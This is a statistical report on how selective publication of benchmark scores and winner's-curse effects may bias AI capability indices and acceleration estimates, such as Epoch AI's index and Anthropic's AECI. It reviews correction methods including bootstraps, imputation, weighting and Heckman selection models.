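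Other metrics also suggest that progress accelerated. Epoch AI now estimates that its index accelerated by 90% in 2024, and compares this with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon. METR, which evaluates AI models, runs those tests itself and measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes people. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested four metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, the time horizon and a composite of mathematics benchmarks. A separate trend line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, described the data best. It was two to three times as steep as the line for other models.

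The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on this test, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, though there is also only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three metrics that accelerated lean toward programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their effort. So the speed-up looks real on those tasks, but may be smaller on others. Selective publication can't explain that pattern on tests that developers don't report themselves, although training aimed at such tests could.

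### The winner's curse at the frontier

A trend line through the best models would sit too high even if every developer published every result. Analysts usually draw the line through models that beat all earlier scores when they came out, and those models, like the highest-rated of several variants on Chatbot Arena, tend to have benefited from some luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

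The intervals of the top four models in September 2026 imply a standard error of about 1.8 points. If all four were equally able and their errors were independent, the highest estimate would be 1.9 points too high on average.

As with selective publication, a constant excess doesn't change the slope. But if the number of evenly matched contenders grew from two to ten over three years, the expected excess would rise from 1.0 point to 2.8, adding another 0.6 points a year. Noisier estimates for the newest models would have a similar effect.

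Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, propose a correction for single leaderboards. It uses the results on individual tasks to imitate the original contest:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks, with replacement, that is smaller than the full set. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, they draw 268.
2. Rank all the models on that sample, and note how far the winner's score on it exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark.
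3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by the square root of (sample size / full size), here 0.73, because a smaller sample exaggerates luck. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Each sample has to contain fewer tasks than the benchmark because an ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, can fail when models are nearly tied.

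On SWE-bench Verified, where 173 models had attempted 500 software tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2%. The correction lowers that top score by 0.9 percentage points. Seven of the 13 records set during 2025 beat the previous record by less than this. Xu and colleagues identified a leading group of 13 models that they could not separate using the data. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them.

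One test of the method ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, it reduced the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21.

This correction cannot be applied directly to the Epoch index, which mostly has overall percentages rather than results for each task. As a rough guide, 0.9 percentage points at a score of 79% corresponds to 0.7 ability points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and 0.3 on one with ARC-AGI's, or about two weeks of progress at most. The correction treats the pool of models as given, so it does not adjust for a developer that tries several variants and submits the luckiest.

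A simpler check is to stop selecting models by their scores. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI repeated the test for acceleration on all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. It also interpolated between records so that more frequent launches wouldn't look like faster progress. Its broad conclusions held each time, which suggests that the winner's curse did not produce the acceleration.

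### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses a trend line of this kind to help judge whether AI is speeding up its own research, which bears on its safety commitments. One of the company's thresholds concerns AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic introduced its version of the Epoch index, the AECI, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.

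The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and models connect the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. To measure the trend, Anthropic takes each model's best configuration, keeps only its own models that advance the frontier, and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen earlier model. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one measures acceleration. Third-party notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list the slopes from the card.

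| Lines meet at | Earlier growth (points a year) | Later growth (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio is the least reliable. Only about two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so an error of three points in the newer model's score changes the later slope by 18 points a year. An error that large is quite possible, since most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

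Anthropic knows its own unpublished results, so withholding scores from the public doesn't bias its estimates for its own models. Selection happens earlier, when staff decide which benchmarks to build and track. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty and concedes that using the tests it regularly tracks "itself has a selection effect". It computed error bars by refitting the index on random 80% subsets of the benchmarks, but these can't show how the results would change with benchmarks the company didn't choose to track. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also objects that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal tests.

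Anthropic accepted that its models' capabilities were improving faster but denied that AI had caused a twofold acceleration. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers responsible for the gains, who attributed them to human work. It could not publish the details.

Anthropic has since changed the set of tests. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, it based its estimate for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, on 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches, and the plotted values of older models also shifted slightly. If the evaluations are equally informative, the smaller set makes the random error about 50% larger. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the acceleration of its research was in line with current trends. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz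 (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing new figures from METR.

Those figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

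When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would be a change in bias that creates a false acceleration, and even a small change could have this effect. Suppose measured growth was 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, close to the earlier slopes in the April card, and 1.9 times that, or 28.5 points, in the following year. If scores around October 2025 were four points too low, correcting them would raise the earlier growth to 17.5 points a year and cut the later growth to 24.5, for a ratio of 1.4.

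## Tests for the bias in existing indices

Ho and colleagues made the most direct published attempt to look for the effects of selective publication in an index. They reasoned that if developers train for certain benchmarks or report results selectively, models should look more capable on the benchmarks developers report than on those they ignore.

### Reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) had ever published a score on it. Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine optimized-for ones. They compared these with the ten unreported benchmarks with scores for the most models, estimating model abilities separately from each group.

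Separate fits put ability estimates on different scales, so the two groups need a benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues put one benchmark in both groups, fixed its difficulty and slope, and averaged the difference between each model's two ability estimates. They then repeated this with every other benchmark as the shared one.

Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 2.9 points on the current index. The paper equates this to a sixth of a year of progress. At its main estimate of 0.55 units a year, the difference is closer to a fifth of a year, although a sixth would fit the faster rate of 0.689 units a year that the paper found after spring 2024.

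To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two equal groups, 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random splits quite often produced a gap at least as large. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically.

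This result is weak evidence against a bias, because the test had little power. A p-value of 0.22 for a 2.9-point gap implies that random splits typically differ by 2.3 to 3.7 points, depending on whether the test counted gaps in one direction or both. With that much noise, a true gap of two points would reach significance only about one time in seven. For the test to detect a gap four times out of five, the gap would have to be at least 6.5 to 9 points.

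The shared benchmark creates a more basic problem. If every model scores too high by the same amount on the reported benchmarks, the fit treats those benchmarks as easier, and the two ability estimates agree despite the inflated scores.

Even when only some models have inflated scores, the gaps tend to cancel. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally able, but A's score on one reported benchmark is four ability points too high. If we fit both models on that benchmark and the shared one, with equal slopes, A comes out one point too high and B one point too low, so the average gap is zero. A nonzero average gap can therefore come mainly from models that have no informative score on the shared benchmark. Comparing the gaps of different developers' models would reveal more, since A's gap is two points larger than B's.

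The labels are also coarse, because a single score from one developer was enough to label a benchmark "optimized-for" for every model. The nine reported benchmarks in the paper's lists are Aider Polyglot, Cybench, FrontierMath, LiveBench, OSWorld, OTIS Mock AIME, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and VideoMME. Epoch AI runs three of these itself, and Cybench is the only one for which Epoch's current index relies on developers' reports. The test therefore covers very few of the cells that a developer could have left empty by withholding a score.

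Even a large gap would not have shown that developers were omitting bad results, because training aimed at the reported benchmarks or a difference in subject matter would produce the same pattern. The reported benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, coding and computer use, while the unreported ones from those years include identifying where photographs were taken, visual physics, games and story writing.

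### Refitting on random subsets

When Ho and colleagues refitted the index on random selections of benchmarks, the median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 (about 10 to 15 index points a year). This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on just a few benchmarks.

Refitting an index after dropping scores at random can't reveal selective omission, because every refit uses only scores already in the table. Suppose a developer has six results with deviations of +6, +4, +2, −2, −4 and −6, and publishes the first three. The published deviations average +4. If we drop one of the three at random, the remaining two average +3, +4 or +5. These estimates look stable, but they are all too high, since the six deviations average 0.

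Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, show that random deletion is a poor substitute for selective disclosure. They took a nearly complete table of 30 models' results on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, and deleted scores in different ways. In the version that most strongly favoured high scores, a score one standard deviation above the benchmark's average was about seven times as likely to be picked for keeping as an average score. They also tried favouring low scores. The table shows how many places models moved, on average, from their positions in the full ranking.

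| Share of scores kept | Random deletion | High scores favoured | Low scores favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

When three-quarters of the scores remained, preferentially keeping high scores did more than twice as much damage as deleting scores at random. But this rule mostly deletes the results of weak models, whereas a selective developer would withhold results that are poor for its own model. This comparison therefore doesn't measure how far developers' choices have moved a real index.

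### Whether the published scores are accurate

Epoch AI compared eight published scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with scores from its own runs, using the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
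| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.32. A single score would have had to differ by four to six points to be significant. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about one point. Chance or different settings could easily explain that. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on the same test with different prompts and temperatures, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. If the 1.1-point difference were real, it would correspond to about one ability point on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, and less on a steeper one.

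So these developers' scores were about right. But the comparison doesn't cover scores they didn't publish, and a developer could pass it while withholding every disappointing result. For example, Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a figure from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. That figure is the lowest score in the table. The model is also the oldest of the eight, so the omission may have been innocent, but a check on published scores can't show whether it was.

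Agreement on one short test may not extend to others. Even on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's and Anthropic's scores for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by ten points. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results and found that 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, so nobody can check most scores by comparing reports. In 94 of 181 groups of results from several organisations, the scores differed by more than 5%. Among all pairs that more than one party had reported, the rate was only 7.2%.

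Such differences may come from different test settings, so they don't show that developers exaggerate. It is hard to check whether the settings differed. For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, Reuel and colleagues found that the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature.

### Benchmarks the developer didn't choose

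An evaluator can better approximate the missing scores by choosing its own benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on a suite that CAISI had committed to in advance. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, which suggests that the gap came from the choice of benchmarks rather than from false scores.

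In DeepSeek's report, V4 appeared to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, among other models. In CAISI's results, nearly all of the difference between V4 and Opus 4.6 comes from three benchmarks that DeepSeek did not report.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private tasks (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| PortBench (translating software into another language) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
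| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) | −14 |
| Average of the other six | 87.2% | 87.8% | +0.7 |

This is weaker evidence of selective disclosure than it looks, because the first two benchmarks aren't public, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have run them and hidden the results. DeepSeek may have trained more for public benchmarks, or its model may really be weaker at these skills.

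Other comparisons suggest the same thing. The blog post *How far behind are open models* found that the best open models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private benchmarks, and that public benchmarks considerably understated the gap. It warns that several of its "private" benchmarks weren't fully private. Epoch AI reports that the lag on its own index has averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. The index takes few recent scores from developers, so if it does overrate open models, training for public tests is a more likely cause than withheld results.

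### Filling the empty cells later

A stronger test would look at cells that a developer could have filled and didn't:

1. On the day a model comes out, save the score table. List the empty cells for benchmarks that were public and suited to the model.
2. Predict the score in each of these cells from the published scores.
3. Have outsiders run all of these benchmarks, or a random sample, with settings fixed in advance.
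4. Convert the results into ability points and measure how far they fall below the predictions.

If the scores were missing at random and the prediction model is sound, the new results should match the predictions on average. If selective publication has raised an AI model's estimated ability by two points, its predicted scores will be two points too high. The new results will then fall about two points short of the predictions where scores were missing for reasons unrelated to the result, and further short where the developer withheld a bad result.

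Outsiders may also get lower scores because they put less effort into prompts and software. To allow for this, they should rerun some of the benchmarks that the developer did publish and compare each result with the score predicted from the developer's other published scores. Only the extra shortfall on the unpublished benchmarks would then count as evidence of selection.

Training for the reported benchmarks could still produce an extra shortfall. A test can reduce this problem by concentrating on benchmarks that the developer reported for its previous model and then dropped. The developer evidently knew how to run them and had the same reasons to train for them as before. The test should leave out saturated benchmarks, since developers drop those anyway.

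Nobody appears to have published this test, but much of the data exists. Lin and Lin compiled 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations (a model at a particular setting) and matched them with Artificial Analysis's own runs of thirteen of the same benchmarks. When they added Artificial Analysis's scores only where the developer had also published one, configurations moved an average of 5.6 places in an equally weighted ranking. The average rose to 11.3 places when they added the rest of Artificial Analysis's scores, most of which were for benchmarks the developer had not reported for that configuration.

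Extra data would change a ranking even if developers chose at random what to publish, and the average size of the changes doesn't show their direction. So this doesn't show that developers left out bad results, and Lin and Lin say that the unreported results may follow a different distribution. The missing step is to predict Artificial Analysis's results from the developers' scores and check whether the results fall further below the predictions where the developer published nothing.

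### How many cells the test would need

Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting an average shortfall of two ability points, at the usual 5% significance level. If the deviations are independent and have a standard deviation of s points, the number of cells needed is

cells = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / 2² = 1.96 × s²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With s = 5, the answer is 49 cells.

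That is too optimistic because all the predictions for one model share the error in its estimated ability. If each model has p published scores and outsiders fill j of its empty cells, the number must be multiplied by (1 + j/p), which doubles it when j and p are both five.

| Typical deviation, s | Cells needed if independent | Cells needed with five published and five filled per model |
|---|---|---|
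| 2 points (slope like ARC-AGI's) | 8 | 16 |
| 3.4 points (more accurate predictions) | 23 | 46 |
| 5 points (slope like WeirdML's) | 49 | 98 |
| 8.3 points (WeirdML's slope, expected score 90%) | 135 | 270 |

The second row uses the accuracy of BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos used to predict hidden scores with a median absolute error of 4.6 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, or 3.4 ability points in the middle of WeirdML's curve. They could test BenchPress only on published scores. It may do worse on unpublished ones, and this test would look for a tendency to predict those too high.

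With s = 5, the test needs about 100 filled cells from 20 models, and the control needs about 100 reruns. Deviations on related benchmarks tend to be correlated, which would raise the total, so a few hundred runs is a reasonable target. Artificial Analysis had already produced 5,441 scores on 14 benchmarks by early September 2026, according to Lin and Lin.

Detecting a two-point bias for one particular developer would be harder, because all 20 models would have to come from that developer. In the filtered table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used, OpenAI has exactly 20 models, Google has 12 and Anthropic has 11.

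## Statistical models of the choice to publish

Running a few hundred extra tests is expensive, so an index maker might first try to correct for selective disclosure with statistics alone. The available methods differ mainly in what they assume about why developers publish some scores and not others. The easiest methods to use assume that scores are missing at random, which means that the unpublished scores can be predicted from the published ones alone.

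### Predicting the missing scores

Methods for filling in a sparse table come largely from recommender systems, which predict how someone would rate a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. BenchPress, the method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, does this for benchmarks. It converts each percentage score p to ln(p/(100 − p)), puts all benchmarks on a common scale, and predicts

converted score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

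The offsets correspond roughly to ability and difficulty in a capability index. The correction comes from two patterns fitted to the whole table, which allow a model to be better at coding, for example, than its average suggests.

BenchPress's median error of 4.6 percentage points comes from about 20,000 predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid a random half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. Because the test used only published scores, it doesn't measure how well BenchPress predicts scores that developers withheld.

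The difference could be large. Suppose developers publish half of their results, and the correlation between how good a result is and how inclined they are to publish it is 0.5. If errors on published scores have the standard deviation of 6.8 points calculated earlier, published scores will average about 3 points above what BenchPress would predict if it were trained on every result, and withheld scores about 3 points below. Since BenchPress is trained only on published scores, it will predict those correctly on average and pass its test, but its predictions for withheld scores will be about 6 points too high on average. The median error on withheld scores would be about 6.5 points, and four out of five withheld scores would be lower than predicted.

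Even if nobody withheld results, predictions for empty cells would probably be less accurate than in the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found larger errors for models and benchmarks with few known scores, which is where most of the empty cells are. They also built a tool that estimates how reliable each prediction is, and the median error for the fifth of predictions rated most reliable was only 1.83 points. But they trained the tool on errors for published scores, so it can't detect when a cell is empty because the result was bad.

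Newer methods have the same limitation. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compare the text of models' answers as well as their scores, which reduced errors in filling the table by up to 28%. They used a public collection of results in which 59% of model pairs have no benchmark in common. Because they needed true scores to test against, they took a densely filled part of the collection and deleted results at random. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which tests a general-purpose table-filling model on the BenchPress data, notes that naturally missing entries "are not ground truth".

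*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) gives an example in which the chance of seeing a cell depends on its value. The paper's own method remained accurate, while two widely used table-filling methods made considerably larger errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used one of those two, Soft-Impute, to decide how many patterns BenchPress should have. The example contains no random noise, so it doesn't show whether the paper's method could handle a developer that withholds a result because it was unexpectedly poor.

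Filling the gaps in a table of benchmark scores with predictions would not correct a capability index, because the predictions are calculated from the published scores and inherit their bias. An index fitted to the completed table would give much the same estimates as before, with narrower uncertainty intervals if it treated the predictions as real results.

### Weighting the published scores

To correct for people who don't answer, survey researchers often give more weight to similar people who do. If one young person in five responds, each response from a young person counts five times. An index maker could likewise weight each published score by one divided by its probability of being published.

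This weighting works in the earlier example of twenty models, as long as publication depends on benchmark A. Two of the ten weaker models published a B score (20 and 40), so each counts five times. All ten stronger models published, with an average of 50, so each counts once. The weighted average is (5 × 20 + 5 × 40 + 10 × 50)/20 = 40, the correct value.

Weighting fails when publication depends on the B score itself. The five weaker models with published scores all scored 40, so counting each of them twice gives (10 × 40 + 10 × 50)/20 = 45, the same wrong answer as filling in the missing scores. The other five weaker models scored 20, and because scores of 20 are never published, there are none in the data to give more weight.

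If developers sometimes published bad scores, weighting could work in principle, but we would need to know how the probability of publication depends on the score itself. We can't learn that from the published scores alone. In practice, analysts estimate the probability from visible data such as release dates and other scores, which again assumes that scores are missing at random.

### Allowing for more than one ability

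A different approach is to improve the model of the scores. Suppose an AI model has an ability of 160 in mathematics and 150 with images, an average of 155, and its developer publishes four mathematics scores and one image score. An index that assumes a single ability and weights the scores equally will rate the model at (4 × 160 + 150)/5 = 158. An index that estimates the two abilities separately and then averages them will rate it at 155, however many mathematics scores the developer adds.

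The second ability thus accounts for a developer's tendency to publish results in its speciality. It helps less if the developer publishes no image scores, because image ability is then estimated from other models. If models with 160 in mathematics average 158 with images, the overall estimate will be 159. The second ability doesn't help at all if the developer publishes only its best results in both mathematics and images, since both estimates will then be too high.

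Benchmark data can support estimates of a second ability, but perhaps not many more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two patterns explained over 90% of the variation among models tested on the same benchmarks, and that predictions got worse when they used more than two. The first pattern tracks general capability. The second separates long-context and coding tests from web search and competition mathematics, and doesn't rank models by strength.

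Medical researchers have studied a similar remedy for outcome reporting bias, which occurs when a clinical trial's report omits some measured outcomes because of their results. Kirkham, Riley and Williamson report in *Is multivariate meta-analysis a solution for reducing the impact of outcome reporting* that researchers suspected this bias in at least one trial in 34% of 283 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. In simulations for *A multivariate meta-analysis approach for reducing the impact of outcome reporting bias* (2012), they analysed two related outcomes together, so that the reported one provided information about the missing one. This reduced the bias but did not remove it, and it helped more when the outcomes were more strongly correlated.

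A simple case shows why. Suppose every trial reports outcome A, but trials report outcome B only when it is above its true average. The published B results will then be 0.8 standard deviations too high on average. If A and B have a correlation of 0.5, the trials that reported B will also be 0.4 standard deviations too high on A. The analyst can see this by comparing them with the other trials, infers that they are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 too high on B, and subtracts that amount. The bias falls from 0.8 to 0.6. In general,

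remaining bias = original bias × (1 − correlation²)

so a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the bias and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%. This assumes that the trials are equally precise and that the analyst knows the correlation.

To correct for selection, this approach needs correlation between benchmarks in how scores deviate from what general ability predicts. The median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, but most of that comes from general ability, which an index already uses. The correlation between the deviations is probably much lower, and at 0.3 it would remove only 9% of the bias. When much of the data is missing, Kirkham and colleagues recommend first asking the researchers for the unreported results, and using the statistical method if that fails.

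### Heckman's two equations

None of these methods uses the developer's decision to publish as evidence about the missing score. The economist James Heckman published a method in 1979 that does. In a standard example, a bank wants to predict repayment but can observe it only for the loans it granted. If loan officers turned down applicants who seemed unreliable in person, the applicants they accepted will repay more often than rejected applicants who look the same on paper would have.

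For benchmarks, the method has one equation for the score and another for the decision:

score = prediction from visible data + deviation

inclination to publish = visible data + instrument + private reasons

The developer publishes when its inclination is above zero. An instrument is a variable that affects whether a developer publishes a score but doesn't affect the score. Heckman's method assumes that the deviation and the private reasons jointly follow a bell curve, with correlation r. If s is the standard deviation of the deviations, then

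average published score = prediction + r × s × φ(z)/Φ(z)

where z is the part of the inclination that comes from visible data and the instrument. The last term is the bias formula used earlier for a single model. There we had to assume a value for r × s, but Heckman's method tries to estimate it from the data:

1. Use all the cells, filled and empty, to estimate each cell's probability of being filled. This gives z and the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) for each cell.
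2. Fit the published scores to the visible data, with the ratio as an extra variable. The coefficient on the ratio estimates r × s.
3. Predict every score, published or not, without the ratio term.

To see what the instrument contributes, imagine that developers must use one of two announcement templates, assigned at random. Those with the long template publish 80% of their results on a coding benchmark, and those with the short one publish 20%. The ratio is 0.35 for the long template and 1.40 for the short one. If published scores average 51.75% with the long template and 57% with the short one, then

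true average + 0.35 × (r × s) = 51.75

true average + 1.40 × (r × s) = 57

The solution is r × s = 5 and a true average of 50%. The random assignment matters because it makes the true average the same in both groups.

Without the templates, there is only one equation. If every developer publishes half of its results, the ratio is 0.80 everywhere. A published average of 54% could then come from a true average of 50% with r × s = 5, 54% with no selection, or 58% if developers favour their worse results.

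Observed variables that affect both publication and scores do little to separate selection from ability. Suppose the share of results that developers publish rises from 20% for weak models to 80% for strong ones. The ratio then falls from 1.40 to 0.80 to 0.35, which is almost a straight line (an exact one would pass through 0.87 in the middle). Scores also rise with ability in roughly a straight line over a short range, so the method can separate the two effects only by the slight bend in the ratio. That bend changes the expected score by about 0.4 points when r × s is 5, while typical deviations are about ten points, and it has this shape only if the bell-curve assumption is right.

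### How well the correction works in experiments

Howe tested the method on artificial data, where the hidden values were known. Each run had 2,000 data points, of which about half were visible, and the correlation between deviations and private reasons was as high as 0.9. The table shows results at a correlation of 0.9 for the region where at most 30% of the points were visible. Errors are in units where random noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

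| Method | Instrument available | How often a 90% interval contained the value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting by true probabilities | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, in two steps | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, in two steps | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

The two-step correction worked almost perfectly with an instrument. Without one, it had a large error, and its intervals contained the true value less than half the time. That was still better than no correction, which gave intervals that contained the true value only 28.8% of the time on the same data.

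The intervals in the last row contained the value 84.7% of the time, close to 90%, only because they were very wide, so this figure alone is a poor guide to the method's quality. The average error was still larger than the noise, and the method estimated the correlation at 0.14 when it was really 0.9.

Weighting did worse than no correction, even though Howe supplied the exact probability of seeing each point given the visible data and the instrument. Weighting can also increase bias in benchmark averages. Suppose a developer publishes 80% of its results on one group of benchmarks and 10% on another of equal size. If r × s is 2.5 ability points, the published deviations average 0.9 points in the first group and 4.4 in the second. An unweighted average contains few results from the second group, so its bias is 1.3 points. Weighting raises the bias to 2.6 points because it gives both groups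 equal influence, and the rarely published results are the most strongly selected.

These experiments favour Heckman's method, because the artificial data followed the bell curve it assumes and the instrument was valid by construction. Howe also hid half the values in real data sets on California house prices and wine quality, using a known rule that again included an instrument. The two-step correction gave the best-calibrated intervals of any method without access to the hidden values, though no method's intervals contained the value as often as they should have.

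The Papers with Code data had no instrument, so Howe used the same information, a method's results on other data sets, to predict both its result on a given data set and whether researchers had reported that result. The lack of an instrument explains why most of the estimated correlations reached 1 or −1 and others implied opposite directions of selection.

### Looking for an instrument

To correct real benchmark data, we therefore need something that affects what developers publish but not how well their models perform. Howe suggests page limits and the release dates of benchmark data sets.

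Page limits could serve as an instrument for academic papers. If a conference cuts its limit from nine pages to eight, authors must drop some results, but their methods are as good as before. Comparing papers from before and after the cut would be better than comparing two conferences, since one conference may attract stronger papers. AI companies have no page limit when they announce a model. They choose the length of the results table, and a company with an unusually strong model may make it longer, so table length isn't a valid instrument.

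Release dates strongly affect which scores developers publish, because a developer can't announce a score on a benchmark that doesn't exist yet. Newer benchmarks tend to be harder, but this doesn't bias the index, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty. Timing can also affect how far scores deviate from the index's predictions, however. A developer that has had a benchmark for a year can train for it, and the questions may have leaked into the training data. Benchmark makers may also discard tasks that current models can already solve, which would lower those models' scores in particular.

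Comparing only benchmarks released about ten weeks before a launch with those released about a week before would avoid some of this. A developer has probably finished most of the model's training by two months before launch. It has time to run the earlier benchmarks but may not have time for the later ones, so the comparison should mostly isolate the effect of time on publication. Few benchmarks come out in such a short period, so the comparison would need data from many launches.

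Price is another possible instrument, since developers are less likely to run an expensive benchmark. But expensive benchmarks often consist of long tasks that suit some developers' models better than others. A sudden price cut for one benchmark would be a better instrument than price differences between benchmarks.

A valid instrument must also have a large effect on publication. The next table shows how many published scores we would need for an 80% chance of detecting the selection if deviations have a standard deviation of ten percentage points and r is 0.5.

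| Change in the share published | Difference in average published score | Published scores needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 20% | 5.2 points | about 57 |
| From 55% to 50% | 0.4 points | about 10,000 |

Microsoft's August 2026 table contains 8,713 scores in total, so a weak instrument would be useless even if it were perfectly valid.

The best instrument would probably be a lottery. After a developer has finished training a model, an outside organisation could choose benchmarks at random and offer to pay for running the model on them if the developer agrees to publish the scores. The draw couldn't affect the scores, and its effect on publication would depend on how many developers accepted the offer.

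### Exams that let students choose their questions

The closest precedent for this problem is in educational testing, where some exams let students choose which questions to answer. To compare students fairly, examiners must adjust for the difficulty of the questions each student chose. To do that, they need to know how students would have done on the questions they skipped, which is normally never observed.

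*On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams that Allow Examinee Choice* (Wang, Wainer and Thissen, 1995) measured how students performed on questions they had not chosen. According to Wang's 1993 report on the experiment, 213 high school students who took the Advanced Placement Chemistry examination first chose among several multiple-choice questions and then had to answer all of them. The researchers concluded that an exam with choice can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary.

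Suppose students can choose which exam questions to answer. If their choices have nothing to do with how well they would do on each question, beyond what their other answers show, examiners can adjust the scores correctly. But then choosing gives students no advantage, and examiners could just as well have assigned the questions. If students do choose questions that suit them, examiners can't adjust the scores correctly without the answers the students didn't give. The same logic applies when developers choose which benchmark scores to publish.

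Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, concluded that a test can include choice, but only with extra work, including collecting answers from an unselected sample of fully motivated students. Portfolios, in which every student may submit something different, can't be adjusted statistically at all. AI announcements are somewhere in between, since some benchmarks are common but 89 of the 231 that Baack and colleagues counted appeared in only one release. Motivation matters too, since outside evaluators may put less effort into a test than the developer did.

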